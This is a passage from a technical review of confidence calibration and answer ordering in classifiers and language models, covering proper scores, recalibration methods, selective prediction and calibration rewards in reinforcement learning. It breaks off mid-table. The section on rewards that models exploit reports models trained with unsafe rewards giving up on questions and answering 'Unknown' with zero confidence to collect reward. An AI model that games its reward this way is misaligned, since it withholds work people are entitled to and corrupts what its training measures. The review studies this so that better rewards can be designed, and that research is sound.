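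| Easiest kind, fails the check | 0.95 becomes 0.73 | 0.99 becomes 0.93 |
| Hardest kind, passes the check | 0.25 becomes 0.50 | 0.90 becomes 0.96 |

Before the check, both reporters rank the easiest kind first. After it, ranking by the overconfident numbers puts the hardest kind ahead, although those answers are right only half the time. The original order was correct but didn't show how much evidence should overturn it. A user could avoid this by learning the combined order from labelled cases that include the checker's results, but would need new labels for every new source of evidence.

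Comparing answers from several systems, as in the earlier example of two merged models, requires a common scale. That scale doesn't have to be probability, since the comparisons would still be right if every system exaggerated its confidence in exactly the same way. But developers who work separately are unlikely to produce the same exaggeration, and they can all aim at the true probability without consulting one another.

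### What people do with a stated probability

The arguments so far assume that users take the number at face value and choose the best action. People often don't, and a false number may then lead them to a better decision. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to a model's advice, then altered the model's stated confidence to improve people's final answers. In experiments with hundreds of participants on four tasks, presenting the model as more confident than it was made those answers more accurate and more confident, even when the original confidence was well calibrated.

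Such an effect makes sense if people give advice too little weight. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 and always moves halfway toward the model's number. If the display shows the true probability, 0.7, the person ends up at 0.6. If it shows 0.9, the person ends up at 0.7, which is correct. But to choose 0.9, the designer has to know both the true probability and how far this person moves. A colleague who takes the 0.9 at face value will be too confident, and the same person may become too confident after learning to trust the model more. The finding is a reason to study how people read the number, but the adjustment still starts from a good probability.

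*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes how even a fully rational person with information of their own may have to trust a model less when its calibrated confidence is higher. For example, a model might estimate the risk of a disease while a doctor independently suspects that some patients have it.

| Model's stated risk | True risk if the doctor is suspicious | True risk if not | Share of suspicious patients |
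|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5/6 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since the true risks average 0.6 in the first row and 0.7 in the second. Yet for both groups of patients, the higher stated risk goes with a lower true risk. The doctor could discover this from enough past cases, but only with difficulty, and would find it even harder to remember.

As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose requiring that the true probability never fall when the model's confidence and the person's own confidence both rise or stay the same. The best decision rule can then always put more trust in higher confidence, which makes the rule easier to learn. They also show that calibrating the model separately within each level of the person's confidence is enough to meet this condition. In the example, this would mean stating 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for the four groups.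 The condition requires the order to hold in combination with what the person already knows, rather than replacing probabilities with a ranking, and better-informed probabilities are one way to meet it.

### Does caring about truth require a proper score?

Philosophers have debated whether action is the only reason to want a proper score. In *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth*, Allan Gibbard (2008) argued that a pure concern for truth doesn't require one. Someone who cares about truth wants more confidence in what is true and less in what is false. Scoring by the absolute difference between confidence and truth satisfies that preference as well as the Brier score does, even though it rewards exaggerated confidence.

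Levinstein gives a more extreme example, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball comes out. A person who gives each color a probability of zero has a total absolute error of only 1, despite being sure that none of the three balls will appear.

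Gibbard's explanation was that we want our beliefs to guide our choices as well as to be true. If someone doesn't yet know which choices they will face, and values a belief by how well those choices are likely to turn out, they are in effect using Schervish's weighted sum, which is a proper score. Levinstein also builds on Schervish's theorem, and treats practical value as the source of all value in beliefs.

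James Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, defends a reason that doesn't involve action. He holds that no reasonable measure of accuracy may rate a consistent set of probabilities worse than some alternative in every possible case, because those probabilities might be exactly what the evidence supports. This principle rules out the absolute difference. In the urn example, a probability of 1/3 for each color is plainly right, yet the absolute difference rates it worse than a probability of 0 for each color, whichever ball is drawn. Joyce's principle is plausible, but it concerns respect for evidence, which goes beyond simply wanting to be close to the truth, as Gibbard had in mind.

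Many arguments in this debate support only a proper score, but their conclusions need a strictly proper one. *Strict Propriety Is Weak* (Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, 2021) shows that a proper score is also strictly proper if more confidence in a truth always counts as strictly better and the total score is the sum of the scores for separate statements. For a single event, a proper score that isn't strictly proper gives the same penalties to a whole range of reports, those on a straight stretch of its dome. Within that range, more confidence in a truth wouldn't improve the score, which contradicts the first condition. This result doesn't answer Gibbard's original doubt, because the absolute difference isn't proper.

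The practical argument supports a strictly proper score only for someone who might face any cutoff between 0 and 1. Levinstein gives zero weight to cutoffs that a person is certain never to face. For example, someone who will never face a cutoff between 0.2 and 0.3 has no practical reason to distinguish between probabilities in that range.

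## Can a good order be turned into probabilities, and does calibrating improve the order?

If confidence meets the ordering condition, some non-decreasing function g turns it into the true success probability. Someone who needs probabilities then doesn't have to train a new model if they can find g. *Recalibration* estimates g from held-out answers that people have marked right or wrong. The main methods differ in which functions they allow.

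### Three ways to find the scale

*Isotonic regression* allows any non-decreasing function. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled answers from least to most confident, and write 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.
2. Find two neighbors whose values fall as confidence rises, and give both their average.
3. Treat them as one block. If its value is now out of order with a neighboring block, merge the two, weighting each by its number of answers.
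4. Stop when the values never fall. Each block's value is the new probability for the confidences in it.

Suppose six answers, from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and right.

| Original confidence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling the second and third | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
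| After adding the fourth | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

No other non-decreasing function has a lower average Brier score on these six answers. But the result gives probabilities of 0 and 1 based on one or two cases, and it gives three different confidences the same value.

*Platt scaling* allows only S-shaped curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

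Here s is the model's raw score, or the log-odds of its confidence, log(c/(1 − c)). A computer adjusts a and b to make the average log score on the labelled answers as low as possible. Multiplying by a stretches or compresses the scale, and adding b shifts it. As long as a is positive, the order stays the same.

*Temperature scaling* divides a classifier's raw score for each class by a single adjustable number, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The most likely class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

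The best T is easy to find. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the average log score is a convex function of 1/T, so repeatedly halving the search range leads to the minimum. However, if the top class is right for every labelled answer, there is no best T, because making T smaller always improves the score and moves the probabilities toward complete certainty.

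### Recalibrating the reporters

The table shows what each method does to the overconfident reporter if labelled answers are unlimited. Platt and temperature scaling use the log-odds of its confidence. The last row adds *histogram binning*, which divides the confidences into bins, here ten equal ones, and replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy.

| Method | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest | Brier score | AUROC |
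|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.303 | 0.816 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.209 | 0.816 |
| Platt scaling | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.159 | 0.816 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.159 | 0.816 |
| Histogram binning | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.174 | 0.720 |

Isotonic regression converts the overconfident reporter's probabilities into the truthful reporter's, and Platt scaling comes very close. Temperature scaling helps less because dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move a probability across 0.5, so it can't turn 0.90 into 0.25.

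None of these methods can improve the base-rate reporter, whose single confidence of 0.65 already matches the model's accuracy. Isotonic regression also can't repair a wrong order. If a reporter swaps its confidences for the two easiest kinds of question, the method gives both kinds 0.875. If a reporter's order is reversed, the method pools all the questions and gives each one 0.65, as the base-rate reporter does, even though the original confidences separated the four kinds perfectly.

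Berta and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. For any proper score, the best recalibration function lowers the expected score by exactly the reliability term. They call the remainder the *refinement error*, which for the Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution.

### Results on real models

Temperature scaling became popular after Guo and colleagues tested it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). On one CIFAR-100 network, it lowered the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

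In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) audited models that take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. One was Laya, whose weights are public. Brom gave it 2,000 short requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible intentions to choose from. He chose the temperature on the first 1,000 and measured calibration on the other 1,000.

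| Version of Laya | Language | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Portuguese | 1.77 | 0.110 | 0.045 |
| Tuned by its developer for such decisions | English | 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.022 |
| Multilingual, trained on 11,274 similar requests | Portuguese | 1.28 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

The second version was underconfident, so its best temperature was below 1. The method corrects errors in either direction.

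Brom also calculated what the correction is worth to someone who acts on the probabilities. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human review, so the model should act alone only when its confidence is above 0.9. For the multilingual version in Portuguese, the average cost per request under this rule was 0.99 times the cost of a review before temperature scaling and 0.79 times after. Reviewing every request by hand would cost 1.00 on the same scale, so without the correction the model saved almost nothing.

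If a wrong action is as bad as 100 reviews, the cutoff is 0.99, and the average loss fell from 3.04 to 1.28. That is still worse than reviewing every request, which shouldn't be the case on average if the highest confidences are calibrated. But each mistake adds 0.1 to the average over 1,000 requests, so three fewer mistakes would have removed the difference.

### What recalibration requires

Recalibration first requires labelled data. If someone recalibrates the overconfident reporter using the success rate in n labelled answers of each kind, sampling error adds 0.159/n to the expected Brier score. That is 0.016 with ten answers of each kind and 0.0016 with a hundred. Real models rarely repeat exactly the same confidence, so isotonic regression must fit a whole curve to scattered cases. Temperature scaling needs fewer labels because it fits only one number, but it can correct only one kind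 of distortion.

Setting a cutoff takes labels too. In Brom's audit, choosing the lowest cutoff at which the sample accuracy met a target failed to keep the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that adds a statistical margin kept it in all 190. (An evaluation counted as a failure if too many of the cutoffs, chosen on repeated random samples, missed the target.)

Recalibration also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, but a change in the mix of questions does less damage if the original order was correct. Suppose, as before, that the hardest kind grows to three quarters of all questions. The model's accuracy falls from 65% to 38%. The base-rate reporter still reports 0.65 and is now badly overconfident. The recalibrated overconfident reporter still gives the correct probability for every kind, because each of its numbers corresponds to a single success probability.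 But if the model gets worse at a given kind of question, the old conversion from scores to probabilities will be wrong for that kind, even if the order is perfect.

Brom tested whether a confidence cutoff chosen on English requests would work in other locales (combinations of language and region), using Jev, a commercial model. The cutoff was meant to keep accuracy at 95% or more among the answers Jev gave on its own, but it did so reliably in only 8 of 51 other locales. Brom tested a cutoff rather than a full recalibration, but both rely on the same link between confidence and accuracy.

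Calibration error can also be low overall but high for particular groups. After temperature scaling, the multilingual version of Laya had an overall ECE of 0.045 in Portuguese, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. The median ECE across request types was 0.142.

Brom notes that part of this gap comes from small samples, since some types had only about 30 requests. With 30 answers in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of roughly 0.15 by chance, so the median is weak evidence of hidden errors. The 0.312 is harder to explain by chance, although it is the worst result among many types.

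A recalibration function that uses only confidence can't correct errors that differ between groups. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 50% of the time for dates and 90% of the time for everything else. The function has to give both groups the same probability. Separate functions would correct both, given enough labels in each group. They would also rank the other answers above the ones about dates, so recalibrating by group can improve the order as well as the probabilities.

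### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

If the scale is easy to fix later, training could concentrate on telling good answers from bad ones. Developers usually save a network at several points during training and keep the version with the lowest log score on held-out cases. Berta and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong version, because reliability error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

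| Version | Reliability | Refinement error | Total score | Score after ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.005 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.175 |
| Later | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.160 |

The usual rule keeps the earlier version, since 0.180 is lower than 0.200. But the later version is better once both are recalibrated. Berta and colleagues therefore propose applying temperature scaling to every saved version and keeping the one with the lowest score afterwards.

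The paper explains the difference with a simple model that separates two bell-shaped clusters with a straight boundary. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the model separates the clusters, and the vector's length determines how confident the model is. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this model it can remove all the calibration error without affecting the refinement error. Training adjusts direction and length together, and the setting that gives the best direction may not give the best length.

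They trained two kinds of image network ten times on each of three data sets. Temperature scaling clearly improved the log score of the versions chosen in the usual way, and choosing the version by its score after temperature scaling improved it further. Choosing by accuracy gave less consistent results. They also tested three methods on 196 spreadsheet-style data sets. The proposal helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on small or easy data sets were noisy.

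These results support Mucsányi and colleagues' idea that a network can learn to separate cases first and adjust the scale later, although training still uses a proper score. Low refinement error alone wouldn't guarantee the right order, because a perfectly reversed reporter has the same refinement error as a truthful one. The score after temperature scaling does penalize a reversed order, because dividing by a positive temperature can't correct it.

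### Can recalibration change the order?

A strictly increasing function of confidence can't change the order, but several common methods aren't strictly increasing.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning create ties, which can change the selection of answers if they cross the cutoff, although Rabanser and Papernot say that both methods leave it unchanged. Ties can raise the AUROC if the original order was wrong. For example, when isotonic regression gives 0.875 to the two easiest kinds, which a reporter had swapped, the AUROC rises from 0.775 to 0.795. If the order was right, ties lower the AUROC, as when binning takes the overconfident reporter from 0.816 to 0.720 while making the reporter perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective prediction for this reason, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which binning, and methods that rescale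 each class differently, consistently lowered the AUROC.

Temperature scaling can change the order of answers when there are at least three classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

| Raw scores for the three classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two classes with scores moderately close to the top score, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. The second has one class with a score very close to the top, which already has almost as much probability as it can get, and one with a score far below, which gains more slowly. With only two classes, changing the temperature can't change the order of the inputs, because confidence depends on a single difference between scores.

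In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the order of two inputs changes at a temperature of about 1.72 and stays reversed at every higher one. They expect such swaps to be rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but a pair can stay swapped after passing such a temperature. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often temperature scaling changes the order of real answers.

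Experiments suggest that calibrating improves the order only slightly. On CIFAR-100 networks, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE but left selective prediction largely unchanged. They cite Galil and colleagues (2023), who found small improvements in the AUROC, and a large study by Jaeger and colleagues, in which the ordinary largest class probability was often hard to beat as a confidence score.

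### Calibration methods that made the order worse

Other methods improve calibration by changing how the network learns, so they can change its order much more. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, asked whether such methods help users find a model's mistakes. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with ordinary training and with five methods known to improve calibration. Three of these were:

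- *Mixup*, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.
- *Label smoothing*, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes.
- *Focal loss*, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well.

The table gives the average AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
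| ResNet110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 0.907 |
| WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.919 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.923 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.913 |

All five methods gave a lower average AUROC than ordinary training on all four networks, though some of the differences for focal loss are too small to mean much. But calibration improved. On ResNet110, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. The declines in AUROC were smaller on CIFAR-100. With label smoothing, for example, ResNet110's AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.829. A network trained on ImageNet showed the same general pattern.

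Differences in accuracy don't explain these results, though they can affect AUROC. Zhu and colleagues' risk-coverage figures imply that ResNet110 was about 94% accurate whether it was trained normally, with mixup or with label smoothing.

They attribute the harm to lower confidence in right answers. Suppose a network is right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.98 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its overall average confidence is 0.97, which is higher than its accuracy. A training method could correct this by lowering average confidence in the right answers to 0.95, but that would narrow the gap between right and wrong answers from 0.13 to 0.10. Lowering average confidence in the wrong answers to 0.31 instead would give nearly the same overall average and make mistakes much easier to find. Comparing overall average confidence with accuracy doesn't distinguish between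 the two corrections.

The harm also depends on the cutoff. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of right answers on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet110 also accepted 45% of its mistakes, compared with 41% for mixup. Mixup was slightly better by this measure on all four networks. A user who wants to discard only a few answers might therefore prefer mixup, despite its lower AUROC.

Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling. When they chose the temperature on held-out data, scaling made mistakes slightly harder to find. Even when they chose the temperature that worked best for finding mistakes on the test data itself, the improvement was negligible. Galil and colleagues' small gains are consistent with this, because a temperature that changes the order of only some answers can make mistakes easier or harder to find.

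*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a longer study by the same group, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, found similar harm from popular methods for detecting inputs that belong to none of the classes a model knows. These methods also tend to lower confidence in right answers. To fix this, the researchers look for *flat minima*, training solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect its performance. They report that this lowers confidence in mistakes but not in right answers. It improved the detection of mistakes on ordinary data, on data where some classes were rare, and on images that differed from the training data.

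### Where the remaining gap comes from

If changing the scale doesn't help a model choose which questions to answer, what would? Rabanser and Papernot list five sources of the gap between a model's accuracy and that of their ideal selection, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one:

| Source | Meaning | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input doesn't determine the right answer | Cleaner or repeated labels |
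| Approximation | The model's answers are worse than the best ones the input allows | A more capable model |
| Ranking | The model accepts the wrong cases | Confidence based on more information |
| Statistical error | The test sample is limited | More test cases |
| Practical problems | Training is imperfect, or new data differ from old | Better training, or adapting to the new data |

They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of these terms, but the terms can overlap. Suppose the model in the running example gives the best possible answers and has to answer half the questions. The ideal selection would be 100% accurate, and the jumbled reporter's is 70% accurate, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Their noise term, the error rate that even the best answers would have on the accepted questions, is already 30 points, and adding the ranking error of 17.5 points gives a limit of 47.5.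 An exact split is more useful here. Choosing the wrong questions accounts for 17.5 points of the gap, and the other 12.5 would remain with the best order.

Their experiments changed one source at a time, as far as possible. Simple models had larger gaps than more capable ones, both on artificial data and on photographs. They also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The average gap over all levels of coverage was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter they classified as noisiest. This comparison doesn't isolate noise, since the noisiest quarter may just be harder for the model.

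To test the ranking term, they compared temperature scaling with two methods that can reorder answers more freely. *Self-adaptive training*, which revises doubtful labels as the network learns, reduced the gap slightly. A *deep ensemble*, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced it most. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of Gemma also improved the order, while temperature scaling improved only Gemma's calibration.

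Another way to get more information is to compare a network's predictions at different points in its own training. If they keep changing for a particular input, the final answer is less trustworthy. In experiments with ResNet-18 networks, Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, measured the average gap for several such methods:

| Source of confidence | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
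| Largest class probability | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Stability during training | 0.009 | 0.007 |

FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes. On both data sets, the two alternatives cut the gap by about half or more. Checking stability takes less computation than building an ensemble because it needs only one trained network.

A developer can also test whether a model has unused information about its mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict from a classifier's internal features whether each answer was wrong, then compared its squared error with that of the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage barely changed as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it grew for ordinary confidence, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles.

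Some of this advantage could come from a better scale instead of a better order. But on CIFAR-100 the advantage grew after temperature scaling, which had already corrected much of the scale. This suggests the classifier's features contained information about its mistakes that its confidence left out. Replacing the original confidence with the small network's predictions could then improve both the probabilities and the order.

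## What happens when language models are trained and judged by each standard?

Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the log score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to make them calibrated. If the responses that a model rates above some fixed probability have a higher total probability than their share of the training data, scaling their probabilities down a little would lower the loss. Training will therefore keep making this simple adjustment until the two totals match. A chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions shows good calibration after this first stage and worse calibration after the next, reinforcement learning.

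In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program marks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence, its expected reward is p, the probability that its answer is right, whatever confidence it states. Like the flat fee for a weather forecaster, this reward is proper but gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly.

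### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence is c = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns an average of 0.64, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

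The Brier score alone would reward predictably bad answers, as the direct loss on a classifier's confidence did. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, while an answer with an 80% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.8 would earn −0.16 on average. The extra point for being right removes this advantage only if the penalty isn't too large. The table gives the expected value of four rewards when confidence is truthful.

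| Success probability | Correctness only | Minus Brier score (RLCR) | Minus twice the Brier score | Minus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is the log score plus one point for a right answer, a model that has an even chance of being right does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. The log penalty has no upper limit, so at low confidence the penalty on a right answer is larger than the point added for being right. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer scores 1 + ln 0.1, or −1.30, and a wrong one scores −0.11.

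### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked needed evidence. The last column covers six other sets of questions, on subjects from trivia to mathematics.

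| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
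| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had by far the lowest calibration error. The second model, trained with the log score to predict whether the first was right, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but this approach requires running two large models.

The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer had the best AUROC but almost the worst Brier score, so it ranked answers well but was poorly calibrated. Recalibrating it with labelled answers might have made it competitive with RLCR, but the baselines don't include a recalibrated version.

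Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE was still 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its ECE was 0.09.

The results were less clear after training on mathematics. RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model ordered the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also reached an AUROC of 0.78 after a warm-up on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 51% to 44%.

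Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with RLCR and found that the cost in accuracy varied.

| Model | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

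In theory, RLCR does not reduce accuracy, because the same answers are best under both rewards. But this applies to the optimum, which training may not reach.

Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It adds a penalty for confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and another for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. On mathematics, all three models had a lower ECE with this method than with RLCR, at 0.18, 0.15 and 0.25.

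The added penalties make the reward improper. If both have a weight of 1 and the model states the reasoning confidence that maximizes its reward, then its best stated confidence in an answer with probability p of being correct is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 when p is 0.50. The reward therefore favors underconfidence. This may help in practice by offsetting the overconfidence that the RLCR models still showed on unfamiliar subjects, but a model that reached the optimum would be better calibrated without the penalties.

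### Rewards that models exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage both honest confidence and right answers. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A truthful model expects

V(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p)

The reward is safe if V never falls as p rises. Because the confidence is already at its best value, a tiny change in it has no first-order effect on the expected reward. The slope of V is therefore f(p) − g(p), so a likelier answer has a higher expected reward wherever the reward for being right exceeds the reward for being wrong at the same confidence. Under a proper score, this difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so checking that it isn't negative near zero confidence is enough.

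RLCR passes this test because f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. Subtracting twice the Brier score fails, since a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The log score also fails, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with safe and unsafe rewards. The table gives its accuracy on the hardest questions in two sets of math problems, and on the easiest and hardest questions in a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed.

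| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| RLCR | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness minus log score | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models stopped attempting questions and gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the Brier score had double weight in the reward, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, since a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 0.50. With the log score, the break-even point is about 0.65, and accuracy fell further.

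But the theory doesn't predict when a model will learn the trick. Both unsafe rewards did little damage on BigMath, although the model could answer only a third of the hard questions there, and Tan and colleagues leave this unexplained. A reward that seems harmless in one experiment may therefore ruin a model in another.

They also found that the log score could be kept if it was multiplied by about 0.19. The model then has an incentive to answer wrongly only when its chance of being right is below about 1 in 74, and a minimum confidence of 1 in 203 would remove that incentive entirely. With the smaller weight alone, accuracy was about the same as with the correctness reward.

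Safe rewards can still produce different models. Some penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In most of the experiments, models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less, even though truthful confidence was optimal under every strictly proper reward.

### Announcing a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models for much of their overconfidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. They propose adding an instruction such as this to each question: answer only if you are more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. For a general target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which makes answering worthwhile exactly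 when p is above t. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3.)

Many tests penalize mistakes without telling the model how much. A model that guesses more then scores better if the penalty is light, and one that abstains more scores better if it is heavy, so neither is best in general. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can score best at every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the confidence target the penalty implies, and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. The model never has to state its confidence as a number, so it can avoid awkward statements like being "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

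To do well at every target in this test, a model has to estimate probabilities accurately, not just order them correctly, even though it states no number. The 75% target has the same stakes as the earlier example in which the overconfident reporter lost 0.40 points per question.

In fact, RLCR's reward is an average over such tests. Suppose the target is random, with density 2(1 − t), so that low targets are more common. A model with confidence c answers whenever the target is below c. Its average reward is

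- if the answer is right, the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is 1 − (1 − c)²
- if the answer is wrong, minus the integral of 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is −c²

These are exactly RLCR's two rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that other continuous mixes of targets also give safe rewards. They also prove that every safe reward is such a mix plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the constant for wrong answers is no larger than the constant for right ones.

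The mix of targets still matters for training. If every target is equally likely, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), which has no lower limit. This reward is safe in theory, but the model trained with it answered only 33% of the easiest DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for the correctness reward.

Lee and Lee also tested a training method based on behavioral calibration. On mathematics, its accuracy and ECE were almost the same as RLCR's for both Qwen models. On other subjects, it left Qwen3-8B worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.22.

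### Training on the order alone

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model meant to abstain when unsure should be trained directly to order its confidence estimates correctly. Their method, RLSR, ranks 1,536 answers at a time by stated confidence (32 answers to each of 48 questions). Answers with higher confidence get more weight, and each weight equals the one AURC gives to a mistake at that rank. The model's reward for an answer is plus that weight if the answer is right and minus that weight if it is wrong. Confidence affects the reward only through rank, so dividing every confidence by ten would change nothing.

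The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA.

| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Of the most confident 50% | AURC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
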